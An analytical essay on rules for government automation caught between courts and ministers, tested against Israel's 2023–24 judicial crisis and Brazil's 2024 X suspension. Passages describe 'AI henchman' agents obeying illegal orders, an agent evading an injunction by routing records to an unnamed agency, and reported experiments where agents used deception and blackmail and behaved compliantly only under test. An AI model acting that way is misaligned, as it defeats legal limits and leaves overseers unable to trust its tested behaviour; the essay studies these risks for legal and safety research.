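# Israel's judicial crisis and Brazil's suspension of X as tests of government automation that obeys courts

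## How can past disputes between ministers and judges test a rule for government automation?

A court-bound system is a proposed type of automated government system that would carry out court orders and refuse contrary instructions from officials. Suppose a court orders a ministry to keep paying a benefit, and the minister instructs the ministry's payment software to stop. When the next payment is due, the software either pays or it doesn't. The same problem arises with software that blocks websites or publishes regulations. Doing nothing rarely avoids the conflict, because it usually gives one side what it wanted.

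The rule can be tested on real orders and instructions from two recent disputes. In 2023, Israel's government set out to reduce the Supreme Court's powers, and ministers hinted that they might not comply if the court ruled against them. In 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice ordered the social network X blocked nationwide, and critics said the court had gone too far.

### Why courts have needed officials

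Courts have always depended on other people to carry out their decisions. In *The Federalist 78*, an essay urging Americans to ratify their proposed constitution, Alexander Hamilton (1788) observed that judges command neither the army nor the budget. He wrote that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and that it needs the executive's help even to make its judgments effective.

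Hamilton meant this as reassurance. He argued that a court that can do nothing without help cannot endanger the general liberty of the people on its own, and that the danger would come if the judiciary joined with one of the other branches. A court-bound system changes that premise. The court still has no army, but its order would take effect without any official's cooperation wherever the state acts through a computer, such as to make a bank transfer, issue a licence or block a web address. That protects the court from a minister who refuses to carry out its orders, but it also weakens Hamilton's reason for not worrying about courts.

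Human officials can refuse their own superiors too. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes that AI agents (programs that do computer work as competently as a human expert) should refuse illegal orders even from the people they serve. It notes that American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders and that civil servants have a right to refuse them, though how far that right goes is unclear. Officials who break the law may also face prosecution or a lawsuit, but an AI agent has no such personal stake. The article calls an agent an "AI henchman" if it serves its principal and treats the law only as a risk to manage. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, similarly expects that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will optimise the executive's AI to obey its superiors, and ultimately the president.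 So a government that automates without choosing a rule will probably end up with AI that obeys the minister.

Speed adds to the difficulty. Government AI agents act too fast and too often for any accountable official to review each act, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The scholars in Lawfare worry that the same speed could let a government finish an unlawful action before a judge can stop it. There can be too little time to reach a court even when humans do the work. In a hypothetical case from *Law-Following AI*, a prison warden cuts off a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner's lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, and because of the delay the prisoner loses his eyesight before anyone has asked a court for a temporary order.

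The Lawfare agenda's open questions include whether engineers can design executive AI to comply with court orders automatically. Whether they should do so depends a good deal on what courts order and how they order it.

### The two courts

Israel has a set of Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution. The Knesset, its parliament, intended them as articles of a future constitution, and the Supreme Court has treated them as superior to ordinary statutes since 1995. Lurie-Pardes (2023) explained in *Understanding the legal drama in Israel* that the Knesset can pass or amend a Basic Law by the same simple majority as any other law, and that the parties in government hold that majority. A government can therefore rewrite the rules by which the court judges it, which leaves the court as the main check on both the executive and the legislature.

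When Israel's Supreme Court hears petitions against the state, it sits as the High Court of Justice (the High Court). The Knesset's *Basic-Law* (1984) on the judiciary authorises it to order state authorities and their officials to act or to refrain from acting. Petitioners go to it directly, so its judgment against a minister is usually the first ruling in the case. The petitioners in 2023 included civic groups, the bar association and an opposition party, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Three Big Cases in Israel's September to Remember*. The court normally hears such cases in panels of three, but in September 2023 all fifteen justices sat together for the first time. There is no right to appeal its judgments, although the court may rehear a three-judge case with five or more judges.

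Brazil has a written constitution and a Supreme Court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), whose members often decide alone. In the first half of 2025, single justices issued 45,712 of the court's 57,065 decisions, or 80.1%, according to the court's statistical report, *Prestação Jurisdicional 2025* (2025). That share is a poor guide to how often one justice issues an order on the scale of the X block, because nearly two thirds of incoming cases were appeals. The report lists only 356 rulings on requests for temporary relief, and 106 of them granted the request at least in part.

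Moraes (2024) ordered the suspension of X by himself on 30 August 2024, then submitted his decision to the First Panel, one of the court's standing groups of justices. Zanin (2024), another member of the panel, also described the case as a single justice's decision awaiting confirmation. The panel took it up on 2 September and confirmed it unanimously, as A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024) reported. For three days, an order affecting everyone in Brazil who used X had the approval of only one justice. A system designed to obey "the court" must therefore specify whether one justice's order counts as the court's.

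### What kinds of order there are

A hard constraint is a rule that a system may not trade off against other goals. If obedience to courts is a hard constraint on the payment software, the software keeps paying the benefit even when the minister can show that stopping would save a great deal of money. *Law-Following AI* describes a similar "side-constraint", under which an agent serves its principal only within the law. That constraint is looser in that it would sometimes let an agent take an action that may turn out to be illegal. It also requires the agent to work out what the law requires, while a court-bound system only has to establish that a court gave an order and that the order still stands.

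The task is smaller but not trivial, because courts issue several kinds of ruling:

- An operative order commands or forbids a specific act. Petitioners asked the High Court for one in 2023, to make Israel's justice minister convene the committee that selects judges.
- A declaratory judgment states what the law is, or annuls a law, without commanding a specific act. On 1 January 2024 Hayut (2024), in *Movement for Quality Government in Israel v. The Knesset*, writing for the majority, declared void an amendment that barred courts from reviewing whether ministers' decisions were reasonable.
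- An interim order holds only until the court gives its final judgment. The Brazilian party Novo requested one when it challenged the X decision, as Nunes Marques (2024), in *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 1.188*, recorded.
- A single-judge order comes from one member of a court that normally decides in panels or as a whole. The X suspension of 30 August 2024 began as one.
- A self-executing order takes legal effect by itself, without any official's signature or act. The High Court can quash a ruling that a religious court gave without authority, and from then on the ruling has no force.

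One ruling can belong to several of these kinds. The X suspension was both an operative order and a single-judge one. The Israeli annulment was declaratory and also self-executing in its legal effect, since no official had to sign anything for the amendment to lose its force. For software, the important question is whether the ruling leaves an act to perform. An operative order does, but a declaratory judgment may leave nothing to do until a later case depends on it, such as a petition against an appointment that the annulled amendment would have shielded.

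Some acts may also be legally impossible for a machine to perform, however clear the court's order is. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an Australian case in which a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter recorded no decision, because a decision requires an authorised officer to reach a conclusion through a mental process. Under that rule, software could print the letter a court had ordered and the minister would still not have made a decision.

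### Replaying a dispute

To test a rule, an analyst can list the orders and instructions from a real dispute in the sequence in which people gave them, then note at each step whether a system following the rule would carry out the order, refuse, wait, or have nothing to do. The analyst can then go through the same list with another rule. The candidates range from following the minister whatever a court says to obeying every court order in force. Under some rules in between, the system waits for a final judgment, checks the court's powers, or hands the conflict to humans.

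The alternative is to invent cases, as *Law-Following AI* does. In one of its stories, set in 2032, a president has a team of military AI agents kill her election opponent by hacking his campaign bus. The story shows why an agent that obeys everything is dangerous, but the killing is clearly illegal, so the story can't show how a rule would work when the law itself is in dispute. Real cases can include such disputes. In the Israeli judgment, twelve of the fifteen justices held that the court could review Basic Laws, but only eight held that this amendment was void. Real cases also include details that an inventor might leave out. Moraes, for instance, suspended one item of his X order on the day he issued it, so the outcome of a replay can depend on how many hours the system takes to act.

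The method has serious limits because neither state ran a court-bound system during its dispute. Anyone replaying the events therefore has to assume what the software controls, and much of the result can depend on that assumption. For example, software that sends out the notice for a committee meeting cannot make the members attend.

People would also have acted differently if they had known the system would obey. A minister might not have bothered to threaten defiance, and a judge might have worded an order more or less carefully. The historical sequence is therefore a good guide only until the system does something that nobody did at the time. After that, the replay is conjecture, and it becomes less reliable the further it runs.

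The two cases can help find faults in a rule. If a rule gives no answer in a dispute that really happened, or gives one that its own supporters would reject, that single case is enough to show that the rule needs work. But two cases, both famous because they were extreme, can't show how often a rule would do harm or how it would handle the thousands of routine orders that ministries obey without complaint.

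### Who resisted whom

In Israel the threat to the court came from the executive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu refused to publicly commit to obeying the ruling on the amendment, Lurie-Pardes wrote in October 2023. In a clash, the army and the intelligence services would have had to decide whether to follow the government or the court. The Israel Democracy Institute reported that the justice minister, Yariv Levin, had already declared that when the court acts outside its authority, it is welcome to enforce its own judgment. Levin was taunting the court with the weakness Hamilton had observed in courts. A court-bound system seems made for this situation, since it would do some of the enforcing.

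Brazil's executive did not do this. Moraes gave Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, 24 hours to carry out the suspension, according to En Segundos' *Juez ordena suspender la red social X en Brasil* (2024), and Anatel passed the order on to internet providers. When he lifted the suspension on 8 October, he again had Anatel carry out the order and gave it 24 hours to report back, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024).

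In Brazil, the resistance came from a company, X. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 1190 / DF* (2024), summarising a petition against part of the order to block X, refers to a statement by the company that it would not comply with earlier court orders and would close its operations in Brazil. According to A Gazeta do Acre, Anatel's president, Carlos Baigorri, said in early September that the internet provider Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies, would not carry out the block either.

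The Brazilian case therefore tests the danger that a court oversteps its powers with help from officials who might have objected. It offers no evidence on whether automation would protect a court from defiant ministers. Hamilton feared a similar union of branches, although he had in mind a court that depends on the executive, whereas in Brazil the executive followed the court. The case also makes the rules harder to tell apart, because without a contrary instruction from the government, a system that follows the minister and a system that obeys the court would both have relayed the order to block X.

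The hardest case for a system that obeys courts would be one in which a court exceeds its powers and the government is right to refuse. Brazil's dispute was not such a case, because the government did not refuse. Israel's might be, because its government maintained that the High Court had no authority to review Basic Laws. On that view, the ministers who hinted at defiance were defending the constitution against the judges. Twelve of the fifteen justices disagreed, but a minister who denies the court's authority over the question is unlikely to accept the court's own vote as settling it.

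## What rules have been proposed for an AI system caught between a court and a minister?

The fullest published proposal is law-following AI, whose agents would refuse illegal orders even from the officials they serve. It works well when a minister gives a plainly illegal order, but it gives much less guidance when a minister and a court disagree about what the law is. Someone has to decide what the AI should do in that case before testing a rule on a real dispute.

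### Loyal agents and henchmen

*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars, proposes applying to AI the principles that govern human agents, such as employees and lawyers. A human agent must follow the lawful instructions of the principal (whoever the agent works for), but an order from the principal is no defence for an illegal act. Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and would require developers to build agents that fulfil those duties. The proposal would not require obedience to every law, and it gives far more weight to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law than to minor rules.

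The alternative, the "AI henchman", would still obey most laws most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police. It would break a law when it expected its principal to gain more than they would lose. Some buyers may prefer henchmen, because legal limits built into an agent restrict what they can make it do. An agent can also be a henchman while working as intended, because much AI safety research aims mainly to make agents reliably do what their principals want, and such an agent will break the law when its principal wants it to.

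Henchmen would be especially dangerous in government, as the second half of the article's prison story shows. If a human warden withholds medicine and ruins a prisoner's eyesight, an American statute lets the prisoner sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, the prisoner can't sue the agent, because the statute applies only to persons. The state then has no official's damages to pay, and in the story it is itself immune from lawsuits, so the prisoner gets nothing.

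An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI henchmen that obeyed illegal orders would remove that obstacle. A minister who wants to ignore a court faces the same obstacle on a smaller scale, since somebody in the ministry has to make the payment or issue the permit that the court has forbidden.

For these reasons, the proposal is firmest on government work and leaves many private uses open. The government powers it covers include starting legal proceedings against people, reading tax and intelligence records, deciding who is eligible for benefits, operating military drones and giving orders to soldiers. An agent would have to pass a test of how well it follows the law before a government could give it such a role. The pre-publication version of *Law-Following AI* adds that Congress could declare an official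 act void if it came from an agent that had not passed. That remedy would help less against a defiant minister, because it works only if officials treat the act as void, which is the kind of dependence on officials that Hamilton described.

### Court orders and disputed law

*Law-Following AI* discusses court orders only briefly. A footnote considers a court that orders an official to stop an AI agent from doing something illegal. Unless developers have built the agent to follow such orders, it will look for ways to serve the official without risking punishment for contempt (disobeying a court). Suppose a court forbids a ministry to pass tax records to the police. An agent that wasn't built to follow court orders might send the records to a second agency that the order doesn't name, and the police could collect them there.

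The article discusses disputed law at more length, mostly as open questions. An agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares, and acting on them could unsettle the legal order. A more appealing option, according to the article, is for the agent to predict how a court would decide and act on that prediction. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance that a judge takes bribes. But many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court, so it is unclear what the agent would be predicting.

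Predicting how courts will rule makes most sense before a court has ruled, and can lead an agent to disobey an order once one has been given. An agent that expects a higher court to overturn an interim order next month could treat the order as a legal mistake and carry on. A human official who did so would risk punishment for contempt. A rule for government automation therefore has to specify whether an order in force binds the agent regardless of what the agent expects to happen on appeal.

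The article lists the conflict between courts and the executive among its questions for future research. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and some constitutional theorists deny that courts have the last word on what the law means. The article leaves open whether a statute could require AI agents to refuse to follow a president's interpretation.

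It also describes a danger from the courts. If agents throughout the government follow judges' interpretations of the law, one district judge could change the behaviour of all the agents with a single ruling, even a mistaken one. The article suggests that disputes about the law governing AI agents should go first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. A panel would reduce the influence of any one judge, but it would not satisfy an executive that rejects the authority of all judges.

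The pre-publication version of *Law-Following AI* included a further question, missing from the published list, about autocracies, where agents that rigorously follow the law could become a tool of repression. The same worry applies to court orders, because a system that obeys courts will carry out a captured court's orders as faithfully as an independent one's.

### What later work adds

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, and Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the debate. They disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials. The case for building legal limits into the agents is therefore stronger in government than elsewhere.

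The participants also discussed the drawbacks of building legal compliance into AI agents. Software that always complies resembles perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law, as with traffic rules. Some rarely enforced rules would have much harsher effects than legislators intended if they were always enforced. Designers would have to choose whether an agent follows a law's wording or its purpose, and the agent would then apply that choice on a large scale.

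Court orders raise the same difficulty. A judge who wants to block a building grant to a hospital might order a stop to "all payments". An official might notice that the order also cuts off money for medicines and ask the court what it meant. Software that follows the wording would stop both the grant and the medicine money.

Another idea from the workshop was to treat AI systems as fiduciaries, which, like trustees, owe loyalty to the people they serve. A system might owe duties to several parties, perhaps including the general public or even "the Constitution", and would have to balance them. Supporters consider this more realistic than a simple chain of command. But it would be risky in a clash between a court and a minister, because the system would decide how much weight each deserved, and neither could be sure beforehand what it would do.

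*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including O'Keefe, 2026) surveys the wider field of using law to guide AI systems. It treats compliance with the law as a minimum that other safety methods should add to. It also lists the choices a designer faces, such as which country's law applies, which areas of law count, how to interpret them, and whether compliance has to be guaranteed or only probable.

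Their case for law rests mainly on its legitimacy. In a democracy, legal rules ideally come from public institutions that follow procedures people accept. Their survey deliberately avoids choosing between rival theories of law, which is sensible for a survey. But a minister who defies a court may also claim to be following the law, and the legitimacy of law in general doesn't settle which of them is right, so somebody has to decide before the dispute whose interpretation the system will follow.

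AI companies already make some decisions of this sort in documents that describe how their models should behave. *Law-Following AI* quotes older versions of two of them. Anthropic trained its Claude models with a "constitution" that favoured responses with the least connection to illegal activity, and OpenAI told its models, in its Model Spec, to comply with applicable laws. Both passages rule out lawbreaking in general terms, but neither mentions court orders or explains how to settle what the law requires when a court and a government disagree. Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026.

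Kolt and colleagues object that the companies' choices are often opaque and get too little public input or scrutiny. This matters for a ministry because its supplier could end up choosing its rule on court orders.

### Whether any rule would hold

These proposals assume that developers can make an AI agent follow the rule they choose. Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts this in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, arguing that the difficulty is making an agent keep to any constraint, whether it comes from law or from moral values.

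The paper accepts the legal half of the proposal. Spanish law already allows lawsuits and fines against investment funds and other bodies that are not legal persons, so it could similarly place duties on AI agents. The technical half is more doubtful. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, capable agents resorted to deception and blackmail without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions. Other researchers found that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to pass it. An agent might therefore obey every court order during testing and stop once it was in use, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance".

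An AI agent trained to follow the letter of the law may find an action that technically complies but defeats the law's purpose. If developers train it to serve that purpose instead, it has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the contested value judgements that following the law was supposed to avoid.

*Law-Following AI* concedes that current training methods provide no strong guarantee and often fail in the most advanced models. Its main safeguard is testing before deployment, but an agent that only pretends to comply would pass the test. Hernandez Delgado would add monitoring after deployment and restrictions on what the agent can do.

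Defenders of the proposal have a better reply, that the objection counts against every rule. If developers can't make an agent reliably obey courts, they probably can't make it reliably obey ministers either. That is a reason to hesitate before automating a ministry at all, but it doesn't support preferring the minister's orders over the court's.

A court-bound system also depends less on its AI model being trained well. Working out what an order covers may require the model, but blocking a payment doesn't. Once a clerk has entered the order, ordinary software can withhold the money whatever the model does. A minister may still be able to order the ministry's engineers to remove the block.

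### Five rules

Neither law-following AI nor the workshop ideas provide a step-by-step procedure for handling a court order that contradicts a minister's instruction. The five rules below were constructed for replaying disputes and are not published proposals.

Every rule uses the same inputs: the minister's instruction, the text of any court order, and a record of which court issued the order, how many judges decided it, whether it is interim or final, and whether it is still in force. The system first checks whether the instruction conflicts with an order still in force. It carries out both if they don't conflict, and applies the rule to decide what to do if they do.

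| Rule | Test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Executive-first | None | Follow the minister |
| Final-judgments | Is this a judgment that nobody can appeal any more? | If yes, obey the court; if no, follow the minister |
| Every-order | Is the order in force? | If yes, obey the court, even if the order is interim or comes from a single judge; if no, follow the minister |
| Conditional | Is the order in force, and is it plainly outside the court's powers? | Obey an order in force unless it is plainly outside those powers; otherwise follow the minister |
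| Suspend-and-refer | None beyond the conflict itself | Leave things as they are, notify the humans named in advance, and wait for their decision |

The executive-first rule is a baseline, and it is close to what the Lawfare research agenda expects developers to build by default. It is cruder than a henchman, which would sometimes obey a court to save the minister from being punished for contempt.

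None of these proposals closely matches the final-judgments rule. Like the randomly chosen panels in *Law-Following AI*, the rule is meant to stop one judge from controlling the whole government. The panels would do this by involving more judges, whereas the final-judgments rule would have the AI system wait until the appeals are over.

The every-order rule is closest to the research agenda's open question about AI that automatically complies with court orders. An agent that followed this rule would also resemble the one in the footnote on injunctions, which developers would have to build to follow a court's orders.

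The conditional rule is the closest to law-following AI as a whole, because the system uses its own legal judgement, though only on the question of the court's powers. The word "plainly" is meant to limit that judgement by letting the system disobey only if no reasonable reading of the law gives the court the power it used. The system could still reach unorthodox legal conclusions, and under this rule a mistake would lead it to defy a court that had acted within its powers.

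The suspend-and-refer rule resembles "algorithmic resignation", a term used in the proceedings published by Lawfare. In algorithmic resignation, an organisation limits its use of algorithms and leaves a decision to people, for example when the algorithm's answer is uncertain. The suspend-and-refer rule applies when two authorities conflict, even if the system rates one of them as very likely to be right.

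### A payment that a court has forbidden

Suppose a minister instructs the ministry's payment system to transfer 40 million dollars to a group of private schools at noon on Thursday. Opponents go to court and argue that parliament never approved the money. On Tuesday the court issues an interim order that forbids the transfer until it decides the case, which will take three months. On Wednesday the minister tells the system to pay on time anyway.

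The system pays on Thursday under the executive-first rule. It also pays under the final-judgments rule, because an interim order isn't a final judgment. If the court later holds that the payment was unlawful, the system will obey that judgment, but by then the schools may have spent the money. Courts issue interim orders to prevent this kind of loss. For a single payment, the final-judgments rule protects the court little more than the baseline does. It would protect the court more if the grant were paid in monthly instalments, because the judgment could still stop the later ones.

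Under the every-order rule, the money stays where it is. If the opponents turn out to be wrong, the schools will have waited three months for money they were entitled to, and some may have been unable to pay their teachers. The schools therefore bear the loss if the court is mistaken, whereas under the two rules that lead to payment, the public bears the loss if the minister is mistaken. In this example the court's mistake is probably easier to repair, because the ministry can pay late with interest but may never recover money that the schools have spent. The opposite would be true if the payment were for urgent medical care.

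The conditional rule requires the system to examine the court's powers. The system withholds the money if a statute allows the court to freeze government payments while it hears a case, but pays if a valid statute bars courts from stopping a payment before final judgment. The law is often less clear. The minister might argue that the constitution leaves spending to parliament and the government alone, and some reasonable lawyers might agree. As long as other reasonable lawyers disagree, the order is not plainly outside the court's powers, and the system still withholds the money. The system will therefore obey the court in most real disputes, unless its designers set a looser threshold for "plainly".

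Under the suspend-and-refer rule, the money also stays where it is, because nobody has paid it yet. That result depends on which side wants a change. If the schools had received a monthly grant for years and the interim order required the ministry to stop it, leaving things as they are would mean paying on Thursday, against the order. The designers also have to name the people who will receive the case. If these are civil servants who answer to the minister, the minister can repeat the instruction to them, and they will have to choose between the minister and the court, as they would have without the system.

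## What did Israel's ministers threaten in 2023 and 2024, and what did the High Court decide?

The five rules produce different results only when a minister's instruction conflicts with a court order. Whether Israel's dispute reached that point depends on what the ministers committed to and whether the High Court ordered anyone to do anything.

### The overhaul

On 4 January 2023, six days after Netanyahu's new government took office, Levin announced a plan to reduce the power of the courts. According to Lurie-Pardes, its four main parts would help the government gain influence over the committee that selects judges, make ministries' legal advisers political appointees, let the Knesset overturn Supreme Court decisions, and stop courts from striking down government decisions as unreasonable.

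Ministers said they wanted to stop the High Court from imposing its worldview on the government, according to The Times of Israel's *Government tells High Court nullifying ‘reasonableness’ law will result in ‘anarchy’* (2023). Opponents expected this to leave the government with hardly any checks. Lurie-Pardes wrote that many commentators also suspected Netanyahu of hoping to influence his corruption trial.

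The coalition began with a bill that would have given it and the government a majority on the committee that selects judges. A Knesset committee approved the bill on 27 March. The same day, after mass protests, Netanyahu announced a delay for talks with the opposition. The talks failed. In June Simcha Rothman, who chaired the Knesset's constitution committee, brought back the part about reasonableness as a separate bill, as Hayut recounts in her opinion for the Israeli Supreme Court. All 64 coalition members in the 120-seat Knesset voted for it on 24 July, JNS's *Gallant* reported.

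### The reasonableness standard and Aryeh Deri

Israeli courts took the reasonableness standard from English law. Originally, a court could intervene if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, such as dismissing a woman because of the colour of her hair. Israel's Supreme Court widened the test in the 1980 Dapei Zahav case. After that, a court could strike down a decision even if the official had acted in good faith and considered only relevant matters, but had weighed them very badly. Judges were supposed to accept any choice within a reasonable range and intervene only when the imbalance was extreme.

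The case of Aryeh Deri shows how the wider test worked. Deri led Shas, an ultra-Orthodox party, and Netanyahu had appointed him interior and health minister. He had been convicted of bribery in 1999 and of tax fraud in 2022, when a plea bargain kept him out of prison. The new coalition had amended a Basic Law so that he could serve, and the High Court declined to strike down the amendment. Hayut also accepted that a prime minister has wide discretion over appointments and that nearly 400,000 people had voted for Shas. But in 2015 the court had found that the bribery conviction made appointing Deri borderline reasonable, and she thought the second conviction made it unreasonable.

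On 18 January 2023 the High Court ruled 10 to 1 against Deri's appointment. Jeremy Sharon (2023), in *In bombshell ruling, High Court nixes Shas head Deri*, reported that five of the ten also relied on a separate ground, that Deri had given the court that sentenced him the impression that he was leaving politics and could not go back on this after benefiting from it. Abolishing the reasonableness standard might therefore not have been enough to bring him back.

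Shas responded that the court had made elections meaningless. A more careful version of this complaint is that under the 1980 test, judges reweigh considerations a minister has already weighed, and voters can remove the minister but not the judges. Some Supreme Court justices had made similar criticisms for years. According to Hayut, even the critics wanted to narrow the test, for example by keeping it for extreme cases, not abolish it.

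The Deri ruling was an operative order that required the prime minister to remove Deri from his post. The heads of the coalition parties pledged to keep him in the government, but by September Moshe Arbel, also of Shas, held both of Deri's ministries, so the court had got the result it ordered.

### The amendment of July 2023

The amendment added a clause to the Basic Law on the judiciary that barred all courts from considering whether a decision by the cabinet, the prime minister or a minister was reasonable, or from issuing an order on the matter. The clause covered any decision, including an appointment or a choice not to use a power.

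Choices not to act mattered because Levin had not convened the committee that selects judges. The other grounds for challenging a minister, such as bias or irrelevant considerations, usually require evidence of his reasons. When a minister does nothing, there is often no such evidence, and the petitioners argued that reasonableness was then the main ground left. They also feared that ministers would take over decisions from civil servants, whom the amendment did not cover, to protect those decisions from review.

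Before the vote, the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, had suggested abolishing the standard only for certain kinds of decision. Rothman turned down proposals to keep it for extreme cases because he thought nobody could distinguish extreme from ordinary unreasonableness. Several petitioners then asked the High Court for an interim order against the amendment, but the court did not issue one, so the amendment stayed in force for the five months before the judgment.

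### What the ministers committed themselves to

In the week of the vote, CNN asked Netanyahu whether he would abide by a ruling against the amendment. He replied that this would be "uncharted territory", that he hoped the court would not do it, and that everybody, including judges, was subject to the law. A day later his office stated that Israeli governments always respect court rulings and that the court had always regarded itself as subject to the Basic Laws. It said the prime minister believed in maintaining both principles, but not which would prevail if they conflicted.

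Defence Minister Yoav Gallant seemed clearer on 30 July, when he said, "We will act according to the law." The Times of Israel's *Gallant* (2023) took this to imply that the government would comply. But his statement was ambiguous too, because the government's position was that the law did not allow such a ruling. On 10 September, two days before the hearing, Gallant removed the ambiguity by promising to respect every High Court ruling.

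The Jerusalem Post reported the answers that he and his colleagues gave that day, along with some earlier statements. Together with Levin's remark that a court acting outside its authority could enforce its own judgment, they fall into these groups:

| Commitment | Speakers |
|---|---|
| To respect the ruling | Gallant, Arbel, Intelligence Minister Gila Gamliel |
| To respect it if the ruling itself kept to the law | Rothman, who was not a minister |
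| None: declined to answer or avoided the question | Netanyahu, Housing Minister Yitzhak Goldknopf and seven other ministers |
| None: criticised such a ruling or hinted at defiance | Levin, Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich, Communications Minister Shlomo Karhi, Knesset Speaker Amir Ohana |
| Not to respect or accept it | May Golan, minister for women's advancement; Zvika Fogel, a coalition member of the Knesset |

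The statements in the fourth row vary in strength. Smotrich said the court would be working against Israeli democracy if it struck the amendment down, but someone who intended to obey could also say that. Karhi answered the question by asking whether the judges intended to respect democracy. Ohana came closer to a threat when he said the coalition would not accept the voiding of Basic Laws, and Netanyahu shared a video of the speech. But Ohana led the parliament and had no ministry to direct, and the coalition could have refused to "accept" the ruling by passing the amendment again.

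Goldknopf answered "We'll decide together", which at least treated obedience as something for the cabinet to decide. Golan was the only minister in The Jerusalem Post's report who said she would not obey. She did not say what she would do or decline to do, and it is hard to see what that could have been, since annulling the amendment would not have required her to act.

The government gave its formal warning on 8 September, in its written reply to the petitions. It argued that if judges could annul Basic Laws by appealing to unwritten basic principles, every state institution could claim the right to determine what those principles meant. "It is a short path from here to anarchy," it continued. The government was making a prediction to argue against the petitions, not committing itself to disobey. The prediction was still uncomfortable, because the government would have been one of the institutions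 making such claims.

Some of the vagueness may have been a bargaining tactic. Netanyahu was trying to reach a compromise that would prevent the hearing. According to one Israeli news site, the draft compromise would have restricted the reasonableness standard but let courts keep striking down arbitrary and capricious decisions.

### The two legal cases

The government's main argument was that if the court's power to strike down ordinary laws came from the Basic Laws, that power could not extend to the Basic Laws themselves. According to Sharvit Baruch and Rosilio's *The Supreme Court on the Reasonableness Standard* (2023), the government also argued that only a few countries' courts, including those of India and Colombia, had annulled constitutional amendments for damaging a constitution's basic structure, and that those countries, unlike Israel, had a constitution. Israeli judges, it said,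 would have to rely on the idea of a "Jewish and democratic" state, and Israelis disagree about what that means.

The government defended the amendment itself by arguing that courts could still review ministers' decisions on other grounds, and that parliament and the voters should judge whether a decision was reasonable. The Knesset's lawyers added that no court had yet interpreted the amendment, so it was too early to know how much harm it would do.

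The government also doubted that a court could save democracy if a parliament set out to abolish it. Like Hamilton, it saw courts as weak, and it argued that judges therefore should not take on the role of democracy's last defender.

Attorney General Baharav-Miara would normally have defended the government in court, but she supported the petitioners, and the government hired a private lawyer. She and the petitioners argued that the Knesset's power to write a constitution has limits and doesn't extend to destroying the state's democratic character. In other democracies, a second chamber, a federal structure or a constitution that is hard to amend restrains the majority. Israel has none of these, so the petitioners and the attorney general considered a ban on reviewing ministers' decisions much more dangerous there than elsewhere.

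They also accused the Knesset of abusing its power by giving the title of Basic Law to a measure that served the coalition's immediate needs, such as dismissing officials who stood in its way. The government replied that the amendment set a general rule about the relationship between courts and ministers, an ordinary subject for a constitution.

The government had a strong textual argument against the court's power to annul a Basic Law. No Basic Law expressly grants that power, and Hayut did not claim that one did. But the government's argument would also let a bare majority extend its own term indefinitely, as long as it did so in a Basic Law. According to Lurie-Pardes, most Israeli legal scholars, including conservatives, would accept some review to prevent extreme cases like that. It is much less obvious that the reasonableness amendment was anywhere near that extreme, and the justices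 disagreed about it.

### The judgment of 1 January 2024

Hayut and another justice, Anat Baron, had retired in October 2023, and the law gave them three months to deliver their last judgments. The court therefore ruled while Israel was at war in Gaza, after Hamas's attack of 7 October. The fifteen opinions ran to almost 750 pages. Avinoam Sharon (2024), in *Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset*, gives the court's own summary of how the justices voted:

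| Justices | Power to review Basic Laws | This amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Hayut, Baron and six others | Yes, in extreme cases | Void |
| Wilner, Stein, Canfy-Steinitz | Yes, in extreme cases | Valid, if courts read it narrowly |
| Kasher | Yes, in extreme cases | Valid; harmful, but not extreme enough |
| Elron | Perhaps, for extreme harm to individual rights | Valid; challenge premature |
| Sohlberg, Mintz | No | Valid |

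The court ruled by twelve votes to three that it had the power to review Basic Laws, and by eight to seven it annulled the amendment. Both retired justices voted to annul. If the court had missed the deadline for the retired justices to rule, and the others had voted the same way, it would have upheld the amendment by seven to six.

The eight justices in the majority held that the amendment did extreme damage to the separation of powers and the rule of law. Ministers would still have had a legal duty to act reasonably, but no court could have enforced it. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The HCJ Strikes Back* (2024), the majority also worried about elections, because the court had used the reasonableness standard to stop governments from introducing popular benefits, such as free health services, shortly before a vote.

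Wilner, Stein and Canfy-Steinitz would have read the amendment as abolishing only the wider test of 1980, so courts could still have struck down capricious decisions. At least eleven of the fifteen justices therefore wanted courts to keep that power. The eight who voted to strike down the amendment and these three disagreed mainly about whether its wording allowed this. Stein pointed to the bill's explanatory notes, which described a return to the law before 1980. Wilner relied on the rule that judges should prefer an interpretation that saves a law to one that leads to its annulment.

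The majority had the stronger argument. The text covers the reasonableness of "any decision", and Rothman had refused to make an exception for extreme cases. But the narrow reading would have avoided the first annulment of a Basic Law provision in Israel's history, with fairly little downside if later courts had followed it. Elron would have postponed the question for a similar reason. He feared that annulling the amendment in wartime could do many times more harm than leaving it in place.

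Noam Sohlberg thought that even if the court had this power, it should use it only when the justices broadly agreed. Hayut replied that the law lets a simple majority of the panel decide, and that judges may not invent a special voting rule. The one-vote margin therefore did not affect the ruling's legal force.

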